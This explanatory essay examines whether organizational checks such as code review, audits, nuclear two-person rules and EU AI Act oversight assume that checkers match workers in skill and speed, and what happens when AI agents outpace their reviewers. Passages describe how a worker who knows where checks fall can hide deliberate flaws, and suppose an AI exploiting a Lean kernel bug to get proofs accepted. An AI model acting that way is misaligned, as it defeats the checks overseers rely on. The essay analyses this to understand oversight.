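# When Workers Outmatch Their Checkers: Capability Parity as an Assumption of Organizational Controls

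## What a check assumes about the checker

Organizations limit error and fraud largely by having one person check another's work. Many software companies, for example, use code review, in which a colleague must read and accept a programmer's change before it becomes part of the company's code. Suppose a junior programmer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates refunds, and it works in every case the junior tries. A senior colleague reads it, notices that a customer who returns one item out of three would get the whole payment back, and asks for a correction.

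Three things made that reading effective. The senior knew how refund code goes wrong, probably from having made such mistakes. The junior could not predict which lines the senior would read closely. And the senior needed perhaps twenty minutes to review a change that had taken the junior a day, so there was time to read all of it. Without any one of these, the log would show the same approval, but the review would catch fewer errors.

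The junior here is the *worker*, the person or AI agent whose output somebody checks. (An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction.) The senior is the *checker*, the person or system that reviews, approves, audits or supervises that output. A *control* is any procedure an organization uses to prevent or detect error and misconduct.

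Controls take several common forms. With approval, an action such as a payment has no effect until someone with authority consents to it, often based on a summary. In a review, the checker examines the work itself for flaws. Segregation of duties splits a task so that nobody can both commit a fraud and conceal it. For instance, the clerk who adds suppliers to the payment system cannot also release money to them. In a sampling audit, the auditor closely examines a fraction of finished items and draws a conclusion about the rest. Supervision is looser, in that a supervisor watches someone's work or results over time and steps in when something seems wrong.

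For any control that involves examining work, two quantities determine how much it catches. *Coverage* is the share of output that the checker actually examines. The *detection rate* is the share of flaws that the checker finds in the flawed items examined. If flaws are as common in the unexamined work as in the examined work, then:

share of flaws caught = coverage × detection rate

A reviewer who reads half of all changes and spots 60% of the flaws in them catches 30% of all flaws. Of every 100 flaws, 50 are in changes that nobody read, and another 20 are in changes that the reviewer read and passed.

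### Parity and its three parts

*Capability parity* is rough equality between worker and checker in the skill and speed that the check requires. It depends on both parties, so nobody can establish it by looking at the checker alone. A senior programmer who reviews a junior's work well may be a poor reviewer for a specialist in cryptography. "Equality" is slightly too strong a word, because a checker who is far better than the worker causes no trouble, as with the refund code, and the trouble starts when the checker falls well behind.

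A checker can fall behind in expertise, in speed, or in the contest over how the check works, and each affects the arithmetic differently.

Expertise affects the detection rate. An *expertise gap* exists when the worker understands the task better than the checker does. The checker may then read the flawed part of the work and see nothing wrong.

Speed mainly affects coverage. A *speed gap* exists when the worker produces output faster than the checker can examine it. Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour. That is enough to read everything from a worker who writes 100 lines an hour, with most of the day left over, but only a tenth of the output from one who writes 3,000. Skimming would keep coverage up but lower the detection rate.

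A worker who knows how a check is done can defeat it without changing its coverage or detection rate. Consider again the reviewer who reads half of all changes and catches 60% of the flaws in them. If a dishonest worker knows which half the reviewer will read, they can put every deliberate flaw in the other half. Coverage is still 50% and the detection rate is still 60%, but the reviewer catches none of the deliberate flaws. The formula misses this because it assumes that flaws are equally common in both halves. Honest workers don't deliberately put their mistakes where the reviewer won't look, so a control can have an excellent record against error and a bad one against fraud.

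A worker can outmatch a checker in one of the three parts without doing so in the others. An accounts clerk who used to work in audit may know exactly how auditors draw their samples but be no better at accounting than they are. A fast typist can produce text faster than a proofreader can check it without knowing more grammar than the proofreader.

Organizations mostly met these conditions without planning to. They tend to choose reviewers who used to do the work themselves and so have the expertise. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Osmani argues that code review depended on a "happy accident of relative speed," because experienced engineers used to review a change faster than their juniors could write the next one. Teams also learned how their systems fitted together by reading one another's changes, which was mostly luck as well. Osmani argues that coding agents have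 ended the accident, since an agent can write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. This is a practitioner's account, not a measurement of reading and writing speeds. But Osmani likes the tools and uses them to sort incoming changes, so hostility to AI is unlikely to explain his view.

A common reassurance about AI agents is that organizations can contain them, even when nobody has verified their motives, with the same approvals, audits and divided duties they use for people. The reasoning is that organizations have always employed some dishonest people, and these controls have limited the damage even though no one could observe those people's motives directly.

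That reassurance is based on experience with human workers and human checkers, who had overlapping training and read at similar speeds. If capability parity is a recognized condition of these controls, it ought to appear somewhere in the rules that govern them.

### What the rules ask of a checker

The most demanding example concerns nuclear weapons. Under the US Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), no lone individual may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. Whenever a dual-lock system or an equivalent does not protect the weapon, a team of at least two must be present. Each member needs authorized access to the area and a certification in the Human Reliability Program, which screens people for reliability and for physical and mental suitability. Each must also know the relevant safety and security requirements, have "technical knowledge of the task being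 performed," and be placed so as to detect incorrect or unauthorized acts and respond to them. A guard who can see the weapon but does not understand the task would therefore not count as the second person. This long-standing demand for technical knowledge appears in nearly the same words in the department's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, a chapter of an earlier order.

The Department of Energy has stricter rules for the most vulnerable weapon configurations, such as those with exposed conventional high explosive. Nobody may be alone within about six feet of the weapon. Both people must observe every operation and make sure that it is authorized and correct. Someone reads the procedure aloud, then the team performs the operation, and then someone records its completion. If the two people at the weapon cannot both step away from it during the reading, a third person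 has to read. These rules slow the worker down so that the people watching can keep up.

Two other features make the checker's job easier. All operations follow written procedures that the Department's specialists have approved in advance, and if no procedure covers the weapon's condition, the team must bring it to a safe state and stop. The second person therefore only has to compare each act with the written procedure, not judge original work. And because the pair watches everything, a dishonest member can exploit little by knowing how the check works. The Department never compares the two people's abilities, but both have to satisfy the same list, so any pair that complies is roughly equal in ability.

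Few organizations could run on those terms. Financial auditing is closer to normal working life. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of US listed companies, and its *AS 2201* covers audits of a company's internal controls, where auditors check the work of other checkers. For each control under test, the auditor should determine whether the person performing it has "the necessary authority and competence to perform the control effectively." The competence required is therefore whatever the control needs. Similarly, when an auditor wants to rely on testing done by someone else, the PCAOB defines that person's competence as enough understanding and knowledge to perform the assigned tasks ably. The auditor should not use the work of people who are low in either competence or objectivity, however high they are in the other.

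None of this compares the checker with the worker. A manager who approves a trading desk's valuations must be competent to perform that approval, but the auditor is left to notice that whether the manager is competent enough depends on how sophisticated the traders are. Some provisions of AS 2201 do concern the worker indirectly. Auditors should vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year to make them unpredictable, which makes sense only if the people being audited might anticipate them. A change in the volume or nature of transactions is among the factors that affect a control's risk, so a worker who suddenly produces ten times as much should at least draw the auditor's attention. The PCAOB also ranks tests by the evidence they ordinarily yield. Asking people questions yields the least and is never sufficient by itself. Re-performing the control yields the most,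 but the auditor must be able to perform it.

Auditors often face people who know more than they do. For example, a company's pension liability depends on an actuary's estimates that most accountants could not reproduce. The international standard ISA 620 and the US standard AS 1210 cover auditors who use their own specialists for such matters. Under ISA 620, the auditor must assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, and must understand the field well enough to judge whether the specialist's work is adequate for the audit, but need not match the specialist's expertise. The specialist can match the company's actuary, but the auditor still knows less than the specialist and relies on the specialist's independence from the company. The PCAOB makes a related allowance for small companies, where the auditor may count the combined competence of the company's staff and the outsiders who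 help them with financial reporting.

Bank supervisors have written more than most about checking work that is hard to follow. They use "model" to mean a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as how many borrowers will default. The main US text on checking such models was a 2011 supervisory letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance's central idea is "effective challenge," which calls for critical analysis by people with the expertise to conduct it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to make the organization act on what they find.

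Here too, the checker's competence is measured against the task, in this case the challenge itself. But the agencies concede that checkers may not always be able to follow a model's construction. They write that evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. They also recommend outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Comparing last year's default forecasts with last year's defaults requires some statistics but no insight into how the developer built the model. This is close to what can be called a *mechanical check*, whose result does not depend on the checker matching the worker's skill. The simplest example is counting the cash in a till.

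The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving," and told banks to rely on their own risk management for those systems. So effective challenge, probably the best-developed account of what a checker of quantitative work should be, does not formally apply to the workers whose parity with their checkers is most in doubt. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies expected to follow up with a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

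The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Here the worker is a machine and the checker is a human. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 26* requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority," and to support them. *Article 14* requires providers to build the system so that those people can monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The overseers must also be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which it is used.

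This comes closer than any of the other rules to tying the checker's knowledge to the worker, but it still falls short of parity. Someone can know exactly how strong a chess program is, and where it tends to go wrong, without being able to tell whether its latest move is a mistake. Article 14 also has no provision on the pace of output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

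None of these duties applies yet. Under the original Act, all its rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product legislation. It also softened a more general duty of competence. Providers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The legislators cited the burden of compliance, particularly on smaller firms, as their reason.

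| Rule | What the checker's competence must fit | Where the worker comes in | Where speed comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, two-person concept | The task being performed | Both people must meet the same requirements | Reading aloud and recording hold back the work |
| PCAOB, AS 2201 | The control, or the assigned task | Auditors should make their tests unpredictable | A change in transaction volume bears on risk |
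| Federal Reserve, effective challenge | The challenge to the model | Checkers must be independent enough to stay objective | Validation can vary with the frequency of model changes |
| European Commission, Articles 14 and 26 | The oversight role | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations | Nowhere |

Absolute standards are rare in this group. The Human Reliability Program certification is one, but it concerns trustworthiness more than skill. Everywhere else the checker has to be good enough to do the checking, and no rule requires anyone to compare the checker with the worker.

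### How hidden the assumption is

So the assumption is only partly hidden. Any auditor or bank supervisor would agree at once that an incompetent checker is useless, and the rules are explicit about it. But only the nuclear order has a procedure that enforces parity in speed. Elsewhere, a difference in speed is treated at most as a reason to look again.

If a checker is competent to check a particular worker's output, then by definition the checker can follow it, so requiring competence for the task logically makes a separate requirement of parity unnecessary. In practice, however, organizations judge competence by qualifications, experience and job title, which describe only the checker. This shortcut works reasonably well for human staff because workers and checkers come from the same schools and profession, so someone who is good at the task in general can usually follow whoever is doing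 it. It becomes less reliable as the worker moves further from the range of people for whom the organization set the qualification.

Academic work on human oversight of AI has moved partway towards a relational account. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. They call the knowledge condition "epistemic access" and define it relative to the objective, so the overseer needs to know only enough to recognize the risk and choose an action that reduces it. This usefully corrects any strict demand that the overseer equal the machine, since a person may know enough to press a stop button without knowing enough to do the machine's job. They also note that critics of oversight have pointed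 out the irony that organizations often adopt AI to get past the imperfections of human experts, and then appoint those same experts to oversee it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that success in catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. Detectability also depends on the worker, because a clumsy worker's errors tend to be conspicuous, while a very good worker's remaining errors may be the ones that look most like correct work. Gaube and colleagues also count the time available to overseers among the organizational factors, and accept that human oversight may be impossible in some settings. Their framework is for designing oversight, though, and has no threshold at which a given checker should stop relying on a given check.

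A company that meets a competence requirement can therefore replace the worker with one that is faster and more expert, and still meet the requirement with the same checker. Under AS 2201, the increase in the volume of work would at least bear on the auditor's view of the risk, but the checker's qualifications would look as good as before.

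## Which controls need an equally skilled checker

When a company brings in a faster and more expert worker, some of its controls weaken a great deal and others hardly at all. Past frauds offer some clues about which controls weaken most, because investigators usually know what exposed each fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for such investigators, has collected cases since the 1990s. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for.

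### How human fraud comes to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13%, and external audit only 2% or 3%, even though 83% of the organizations had outside auditors for their financial statements. External audit's low share partly reflects its purpose. Outside auditors search for misstatements large enough to mislead investors, and the median fraud in the collection cost $104,000, too little to matter in a big company's accounts.

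More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. People who give tips have usually seen something that the auditors haven't, and they don't need to be good at auditing. A warehouse worker who doesn't know how the company values its stock can still notice a colleague loading it into a private van. The most common warning sign was living beyond one's means, which 39% of the fraudsters did.

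Losses rose steeply with the fraudster's position:

| Position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

The reassurance about AI agents relies partly on the premise that dishonest employees are generally no more skilled than the auditors who check them. Some of ACFE's findings fit this premise. The most common ways of hiding a fraud were faking paper documents (39% of cases) and altering them (33%), which probably take more nerve than expertise. ACFE also asked the examiners for the main weakness that had contributed to each fraud. A third named a lack of controls, 19% said that someone had overridden the controls, and 18% named a lack of management review. Only 7% named a lack of competent people in oversight roles. So in most of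 these cases, the main problem was apparently a missing or overridden check rather than the checker's lack of ability.

But the way ACFE chose its cases makes it hard to conclude more. According to the study's web page, ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026), each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, provided the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who did it. Frauds that nobody noticed are therefore missing from the study, and frauds by people who far outmatch their auditors are the most likely to go unnoticed.

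ACFE also didn't measure anyone's skill. Executives' frauds cost more than nine times as much as those of ordinary employees, but executives can reach more money and have more power to override controls, so the difference may have little to do with ability. The median loss also rose with education, from $55,000 for fraudsters with no more than a high school education to $234,000 for those with postgraduate degrees, but ACFE thinks this likely reflects their access to more complex roles or more resources. One would expect these figures whether few fraudsters outmatch their auditors or a fair number do and get away with it.

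### What the checker compares with what

How a control works is the better guide to whether it needs an equally skilled checker. In nearly every check, someone compares the work with a reference, and the skill this takes depends mostly on where the reference comes from.

| Control | The checker compares | With |
|---|---|---|
| Cash count | The cash in the till | The balance in the cash record |
| Reconciliation | The company's ledger | The bank's statement |
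| Third-party confirmation | A customer's debt in the ledger | The customer's own figure |
| Access limit | The person trying to act | A list of who may do so |
| Compulsory leave | The books while a stand-in keeps them | The books as the usual clerk kept them |
| Review of an estimate | Management's assumptions | The checker's view of what is reasonable |
| Design review | The design | The ways the checker knows such designs fail |
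| Code review | What the code does | What the checker thinks it should do |
| Legal review | The argument of an opinion | The law as the checker knows it, including cases the opinion leaves out |

Cash counts, reconciliations, confirmations, access limits and compulsory leave are close to mechanical checks, so they should work about as well on a brilliant bookkeeper as on a mediocre one. A bank reconciliation, for example, relies on a statement that exists whether or not the checker understands banking. To check estimates, designs, code and legal opinions, the checker has to compare the work with their own knowledge, so an expertise gap directly reduces what they catch. For example, someone checking an estimate of loan defaults has to form their own view of how many borrowers will probably default.

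Compulsory leave, the least obvious of the mechanical checks, can expose fraud even if the stand-in has no talent for detecting it. Suppose a clerk pockets one customer's payment on Monday and covers the gap with another customer's payment on Tuesday. The clerk then has to cover Tuesday's gap on Wednesday, and so on for as long as the fraud lasts. If the clerk has to take two weeks off, a stand-in who credits each payment to the customer who made it will soon find an account that doesn't add up.

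ACFE found a median loss of $65,000 in organizations with compulsory leave or job rotation and $128,000 in those without, and the frauds lasted 8 months instead of 12. Only 27% of the organizations had this control. Few fraudsters stood out for refusing to take holidays, but those who did caused a median loss of $250,000. These figures don't prove that compulsory leave prevents losses, because organizations that have it tend to be larger and to have other controls too. The biggest difference was for management review, which does take skill, with a median loss of $84,000 where it existed and $186,000 where it didn't. Skilled review seems to serve human organizations well enough, but it's unclear whether it would still do so if the reviewers could no longer follow the work.

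A mechanical check works only if the worker doesn't control both sides of the comparison, which is why an auditor should get a confirmation directly from the third party. Bernard Madoff, for example, ran an investment fraud for decades using trading records he had made up. A worker who understands the company's computer systems better than their administrators do may also find a way around access limits.

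They also miss frauds in which all the records match. Suppose a purchasing manager pays a friend's firm $90,000 for advice worth $10,000. The invoice, the ledger and the bank statement will all show $90,000. To notice the overpayment, the checker has to know roughly what the advice was worth, which takes knowledge of the business. This is a large gap, since 45% of ACFE's cases involved corruption, a category that includes kickbacks and bid rigging.

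A simple check can still go wrong. Audit regulators compare their inspection results in an annual survey, and Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* lists the areas where inspectors most often found problems in audits of listed companies. The list covers accounting estimates, which depend on judgement, but also inventory procedures, which include counting the stock in a warehouse.

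### What a loss of skill does to audit risk

Auditors have a formula for how a company's controls and their own tests combine:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that the accounts would contain a serious misstatement if the company had no controls. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or correct it. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it. The product of these three risks, *audit risk*, is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that are seriously wrong.

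Suppose inherent risk is 0.8, control risk is 0.5 and detection risk is 0.125. Audit risk, the chance of a wrong approval, is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.05, or 5%. This auditor catches 87.5% of the misstatements that get past the company's own controls. If the company's staff become much more sophisticated, and the auditor catches only half of the misstatements they would have caught before, their catch rate falls to 43.75% and detection risk rises to 0.5625. Audit risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5625 = 0.225, or 22.5%, four and a half times what it was.

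Auditors mostly use the formula in reverse. They decide how much audit risk they can accept, assess inherent and control risk, and then do enough testing to bring detection risk down to the level that remains. More testing helps an auditor who has looked at too few items, but one who lacks the expertise to recognize a flaw gains little by looking at more examples of it. The company could improve its controls instead, but control risk would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.11 to bring audit risk back to 5%. Control risk might well rise, because the company's own reviewers check the work of the same staff. If they too catch only half of what they used to, control risk goes up to 0.75 and audit risk to about 34%.

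Mechanical tests limit how much audit risk rises when the auditor is outmatched. Suppose the auditor used to catch 87.5% of misstatements, 50 percentage points through reconciliations and confirmations and 37.5 through judgement. If only the judgement part halves, the auditor still catches 68.75% of misstatements, and audit risk rises to 12.5%, rather than the 22.5% it would reach if the whole detection rate halved.

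These numbers are illustrative, and auditors often rate each risk only as high, medium or low. The formula can also understate the risk. A misstatement that got past the company's reviewers is probably harder to spot than most, so an auditor who estimates detection risk from ordinary misstatements will set it too low.

### When checking is easier than doing

For some hard tasks, a checker needs much less skill than the worker. Solving a sudoku means filling a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and a difficult one can take an hour. A patient child could check the finished grid by looking through the 27 groups of nine digits and making sure that the solver hasn't altered the printed clues.

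Sometimes the worker can make the check easy by supplying extra information, which computer scientists call a certificate. A checker given only the claim that 8,051 is not a prime number has to try one divisor after another. If the worker adds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the checker only has to do one multiplication. Roughly, the large class of problems called *NP* consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly.

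Most work in organizations is hard to check without similar skill. If a task is open-ended, such as writing a business strategy, no rule defines a correct answer, and the checker needs nearly the same judgement as the writer. Outcomes may also come too late to help, since a bank has to wait thirty years to see the outcome of a thirty-year loan. Omissions are especially hard to catch. Every sentence of a report on a company may be true, and the report may still leave out a lawsuit that could bankrupt the company, so the checker has to know what the report should include.

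A flaw is often easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but there is rarely a short way to show that work has no flaws. Yet a reviewer who approves a thousand lines of code is roughly vouching that they have none. Even mathematical proofs have this problem when they are written in ordinary prose. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

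AI safety researchers disagree about how far the easy cases generalize. Jan Leike, who then helped lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most domains. Comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in. Reviewing a scientific paper takes hours, while the research takes months. If this also holds for alignment research, people could let AI systems do much of that research and keep control by evaluating the results, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

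John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued against relying on this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, also from 2022. Computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from NP don't show that checking is easier than solving in general. Some problems are harder to check than to solve. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

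Wentworth has also used the example of portable air conditioners with a single hose. They blow hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through gaps, so they cool less effectively than models with two hoses. Buyers often give them excellent reviews because the air coming out of the front is cold. Other researchers have replied that the loss is modest and the buyers' choice reasonable. Either way, few buyers probably knew there was a tradeoff to consider.

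Leike's examples are mostly about effort, and he seems to be right about that. Wentworth is more concerned with what the evaluator misses. Easy evaluation allows high coverage but doesn't guarantee a good detection rate. Peer review, for example, takes a small fraction of the time that the research took, but reviewers still pass papers that are wrong. Nobody at a football match is trying to hide the score, whereas a worker might want to conceal something. If that worker also understands the task better than the checker, Wentworth's caution is the safer starting point, unless the checker can insist on a certificate.

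### A proof that hardly anyone could follow

Mathematicians can now require formal proofs for some very hard work. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically, without relying on expertise or persuasion. People and AI systems write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. Lean's core, called the kernel, is a fairly small program that applies fixed logical rules to accept or reject each proof.

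On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing hundreds of results by an unreleased internal model, many with Lean versions. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which can take one of *k* values. Every rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find, because one correct guess determines the rest. The unique games conjecture is about puzzles in which some rules have to be broken. It states that for any two small fractions ε and δ, there is some *k* for which it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles in which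 no assignment satisfies more than δ of them. If the conjecture is true, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard for a range of practical optimization problems.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and described part of its method as "some alien craziness." The expertise gap was so wide that one of the leading specialists on the problem struggled to follow the solution. Yet the proof came with a Lean certificate, and Lean's kernel could check every step despite having no complexity theory built into it.

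There was less assurance that the papers without Lean versions were correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in the release, around 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

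Formal checking can also catch errors that checkers as skilled as the worker miss. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, fills tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version. According to Quanta Magazine, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process. All were minor and correctable, but specialists had presumably read those papers before publication and missed the errors.

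### What people still have to check

Lean can verify that a proof supports a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. When OpenAI released an earlier set of ten results in August 2026, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered.

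A mismatch is easy to overlook. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something different in code. A definition might accidentally describe something that doesn't exist, which makes any claim about all such things true and trivial to prove. In the Unique Games Conjecture, the number of values *k* may depend on ε and δ but not on the size of the puzzle, and a version that let *k* grow with the puzzle would be a weaker theorem. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses closely enough to notice such errors.

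That takes real knowledge of the subject, but far less than following the proof does. In August, OpenAI listed the exact formal statement of each main result and the axioms behind it, so anyone checking the translation had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, as the technology company noze observed in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The difference can be much larger. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to about 13 million lines of code, but the theorem's statement fits on one line and a good high school student could understand it.

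People also have to guard against faults in the checking itself. As Xena notes, Lean has had a soundness bug in its kernel, and an AI system that learned to get its proofs accepted might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. An author could also slip in an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Most of the remedies are mechanical. A checker can rebuild the proof from its source, run it through a second kernel written by other people, and list the axioms it uses. But somebody has to run these tests, and Xena reported in mid-November that nobody had yet done so systematically on the October release.

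A proof checker also cannot judge whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems, replied that the model had found solutions already in the literature. The mathematics was sound, but Bloom corrected the claim that it was new.

Programmers can use the same technique outside mathematics by proving that software meets a written requirement. The online shop whose refund code went wrong could have required that a refund never exceed what the customer paid for the returned items. A proof checker would have rejected the junior's code, however obscure it was, without a senior colleague reading a line of it. But someone at the shop would first have had to write the requirement and remember to cover discount codes, gift cards and delivery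 charges. If they forgot gift cards, the proof checker would accept a program that refunds them twice.

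## When the worker knows more than the checker

Most decisions in an organization have no formal requirement that a proof checker could test, so someone has to judge them, often someone who knows less than the person proposing them. Suppose the engineer at a small factory tells the manager that the boiler needs replacing, which would cost $80,000. A repair would cost $10,000, but the engineer says it wouldn't last the winter. That may be true, or the engineer may prefer installing a new boiler to keeping an old one running.

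The manager can't tell by looking at the boiler, so she asks for reasons, and the engineer talks about corrosion and pressure tests. To judge his explanation, she would need the knowledge of boilers that she lacks. If she refuses and the engineer is right, the factory will stop in January, and she will have overruled the only person who understood the problem. So she signs. After a few years, the engineer knows that she always signs, and her approval no longer influences what he proposes.

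### Formal and real authority

Economists would call the manager the *principal*, the party who delegates a task, and the engineer the *agent*, the party who carries it out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal with formal authority can always overrule the agent, but she only does so when she is well informed. Otherwise the agent has real authority, because she approves whatever the agent proposes for fear of picking something worse.

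The cost to her depends on how far their interests agree. Let *B* be the value to the principal of her best project, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favorite project. If *E* is the chance that she is informed and *e* is the chance that the agent is, then before counting the cost of becoming informed, she can expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

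The first term covers cases where she knows enough to choose for herself, and the second covers cases where she approves the agent's choice. Suppose *B* is $100,000, *e* is 0.9, and the work becomes so specialized that her chance of being informed drops from 0.5 to 0.1. If α is 0.8, her expected value falls 13%, from $86,000 to $74,800. If α is 0.3, it falls 46%, from $63,500 to $34,300.

Approving without understanding is still the principal's best choice in both cases, because even the agent's favorite project is worth something to her. Aghion and Tirole assume that the two parties' interests are not too opposed. If the agent's proposals did her more harm than good on average, an uninformed principal should reject them all, including the good ones. So a checker who can't follow the work has to know something about the worker's motives to decide whether to approve it. This is a problem for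 the reassurance about AI agents, which is supposed to hold whatever their motives are.

The model also gives a reason to check less. An agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects, so a principal who interferes less gets more initiative. But Aghion and Tirole point out that this doesn't apply when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement. In those cases, more checking makes the agent behave better.

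### Watching without understanding

The manager wouldn't gain much by watching the engineer more closely. Economic models of delegation usually assume that the principal can't see what the agent does. In *Professional as Agent* (1997), the management scholar Anurag Sharma argued that clients of professionals also don't know how the job should be done. A patient could watch a film of their entire operation and still miss nearly all of the surgeon's mistakes.

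Waiting for the results may not help either. If the manager buys the new boiler, the factory will be warm all winter, but a repair might have kept it just as warm. Michael Darby and Edi Karni wrote about such cases in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A buyer can judge the color of a coat before paying for it and the taste of a meal while eating it. But a patient who recovers after having an appendix removed may never learn whether the operation was necessary. Economists now call a good or service a *credence good* if the buyer can't judge its quality even afterwards.

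In their 2006 review of this field, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer distinguish three ways for an expert to cheat: providing too little, providing too much, and charging for something the customer didn't get. Providing too little often comes to light by itself, when the boiler breaks down again. A mechanical check can expose a charge for a boiler that was never installed, since anyone can look in the boiler room. Providing too much is the hardest to detect, because the new boiler is there, matches the invoice and heats the factory.

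One remedy is for the customer to consider what the contractor gains from each recommendation, which takes no expertise in boilers. If the contractor makes $10,000 on a replacement and $2,000 on a repair, the customer has reason to doubt a recommendation to replace. If the profit is the same on both, the contractor has nothing to gain by recommending the wrong one. This works only when the customer knows what the expert stands to gain, and it is easier to learn a contractor's prices than an engineer's taste for new equipment.

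### What the gap costs

It is hard to measure how much people lose to experts they can't check, because the victims don't know they have lost anything. Researchers have instead compared uninformed clients with better-informed clients of the same kind of expert.

Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues did this with taxis in Athens, in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013). Their assistants took 348 rides with satellite trackers, posing as a local, a Greek who said they didn't know the city, or a foreigner who said the same in English. Drivers took both kinds of stranger on longer detours than the locals. They also padded the bill more often for foreigners, who presumably didn't know the Greek system of fares. So the drivers cheated each passenger on whatever that passenger seemed not to know, rather than cheating all outsiders alike.

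*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared homes near Chicago that estate agents sold for clients with homes that agents sold for themselves. After adjusting for the characteristics of the houses, it found that agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer. An agent typically keeps only about 1.5% of a client's sale price after sharing the commission with others. Holding out for an extra $10,000 therefore earns the agent about $150, which may not be worth another week of viewings, and it's easier to tell the client that the current offer is a good one. Agents who sell their own homes keep nearly all of the extra money. They may also maintain their own homes better in ways that the data missed, but the difference was larger where agents had a greater advantage in knowledge, which fits the explanation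 that they exploit it.

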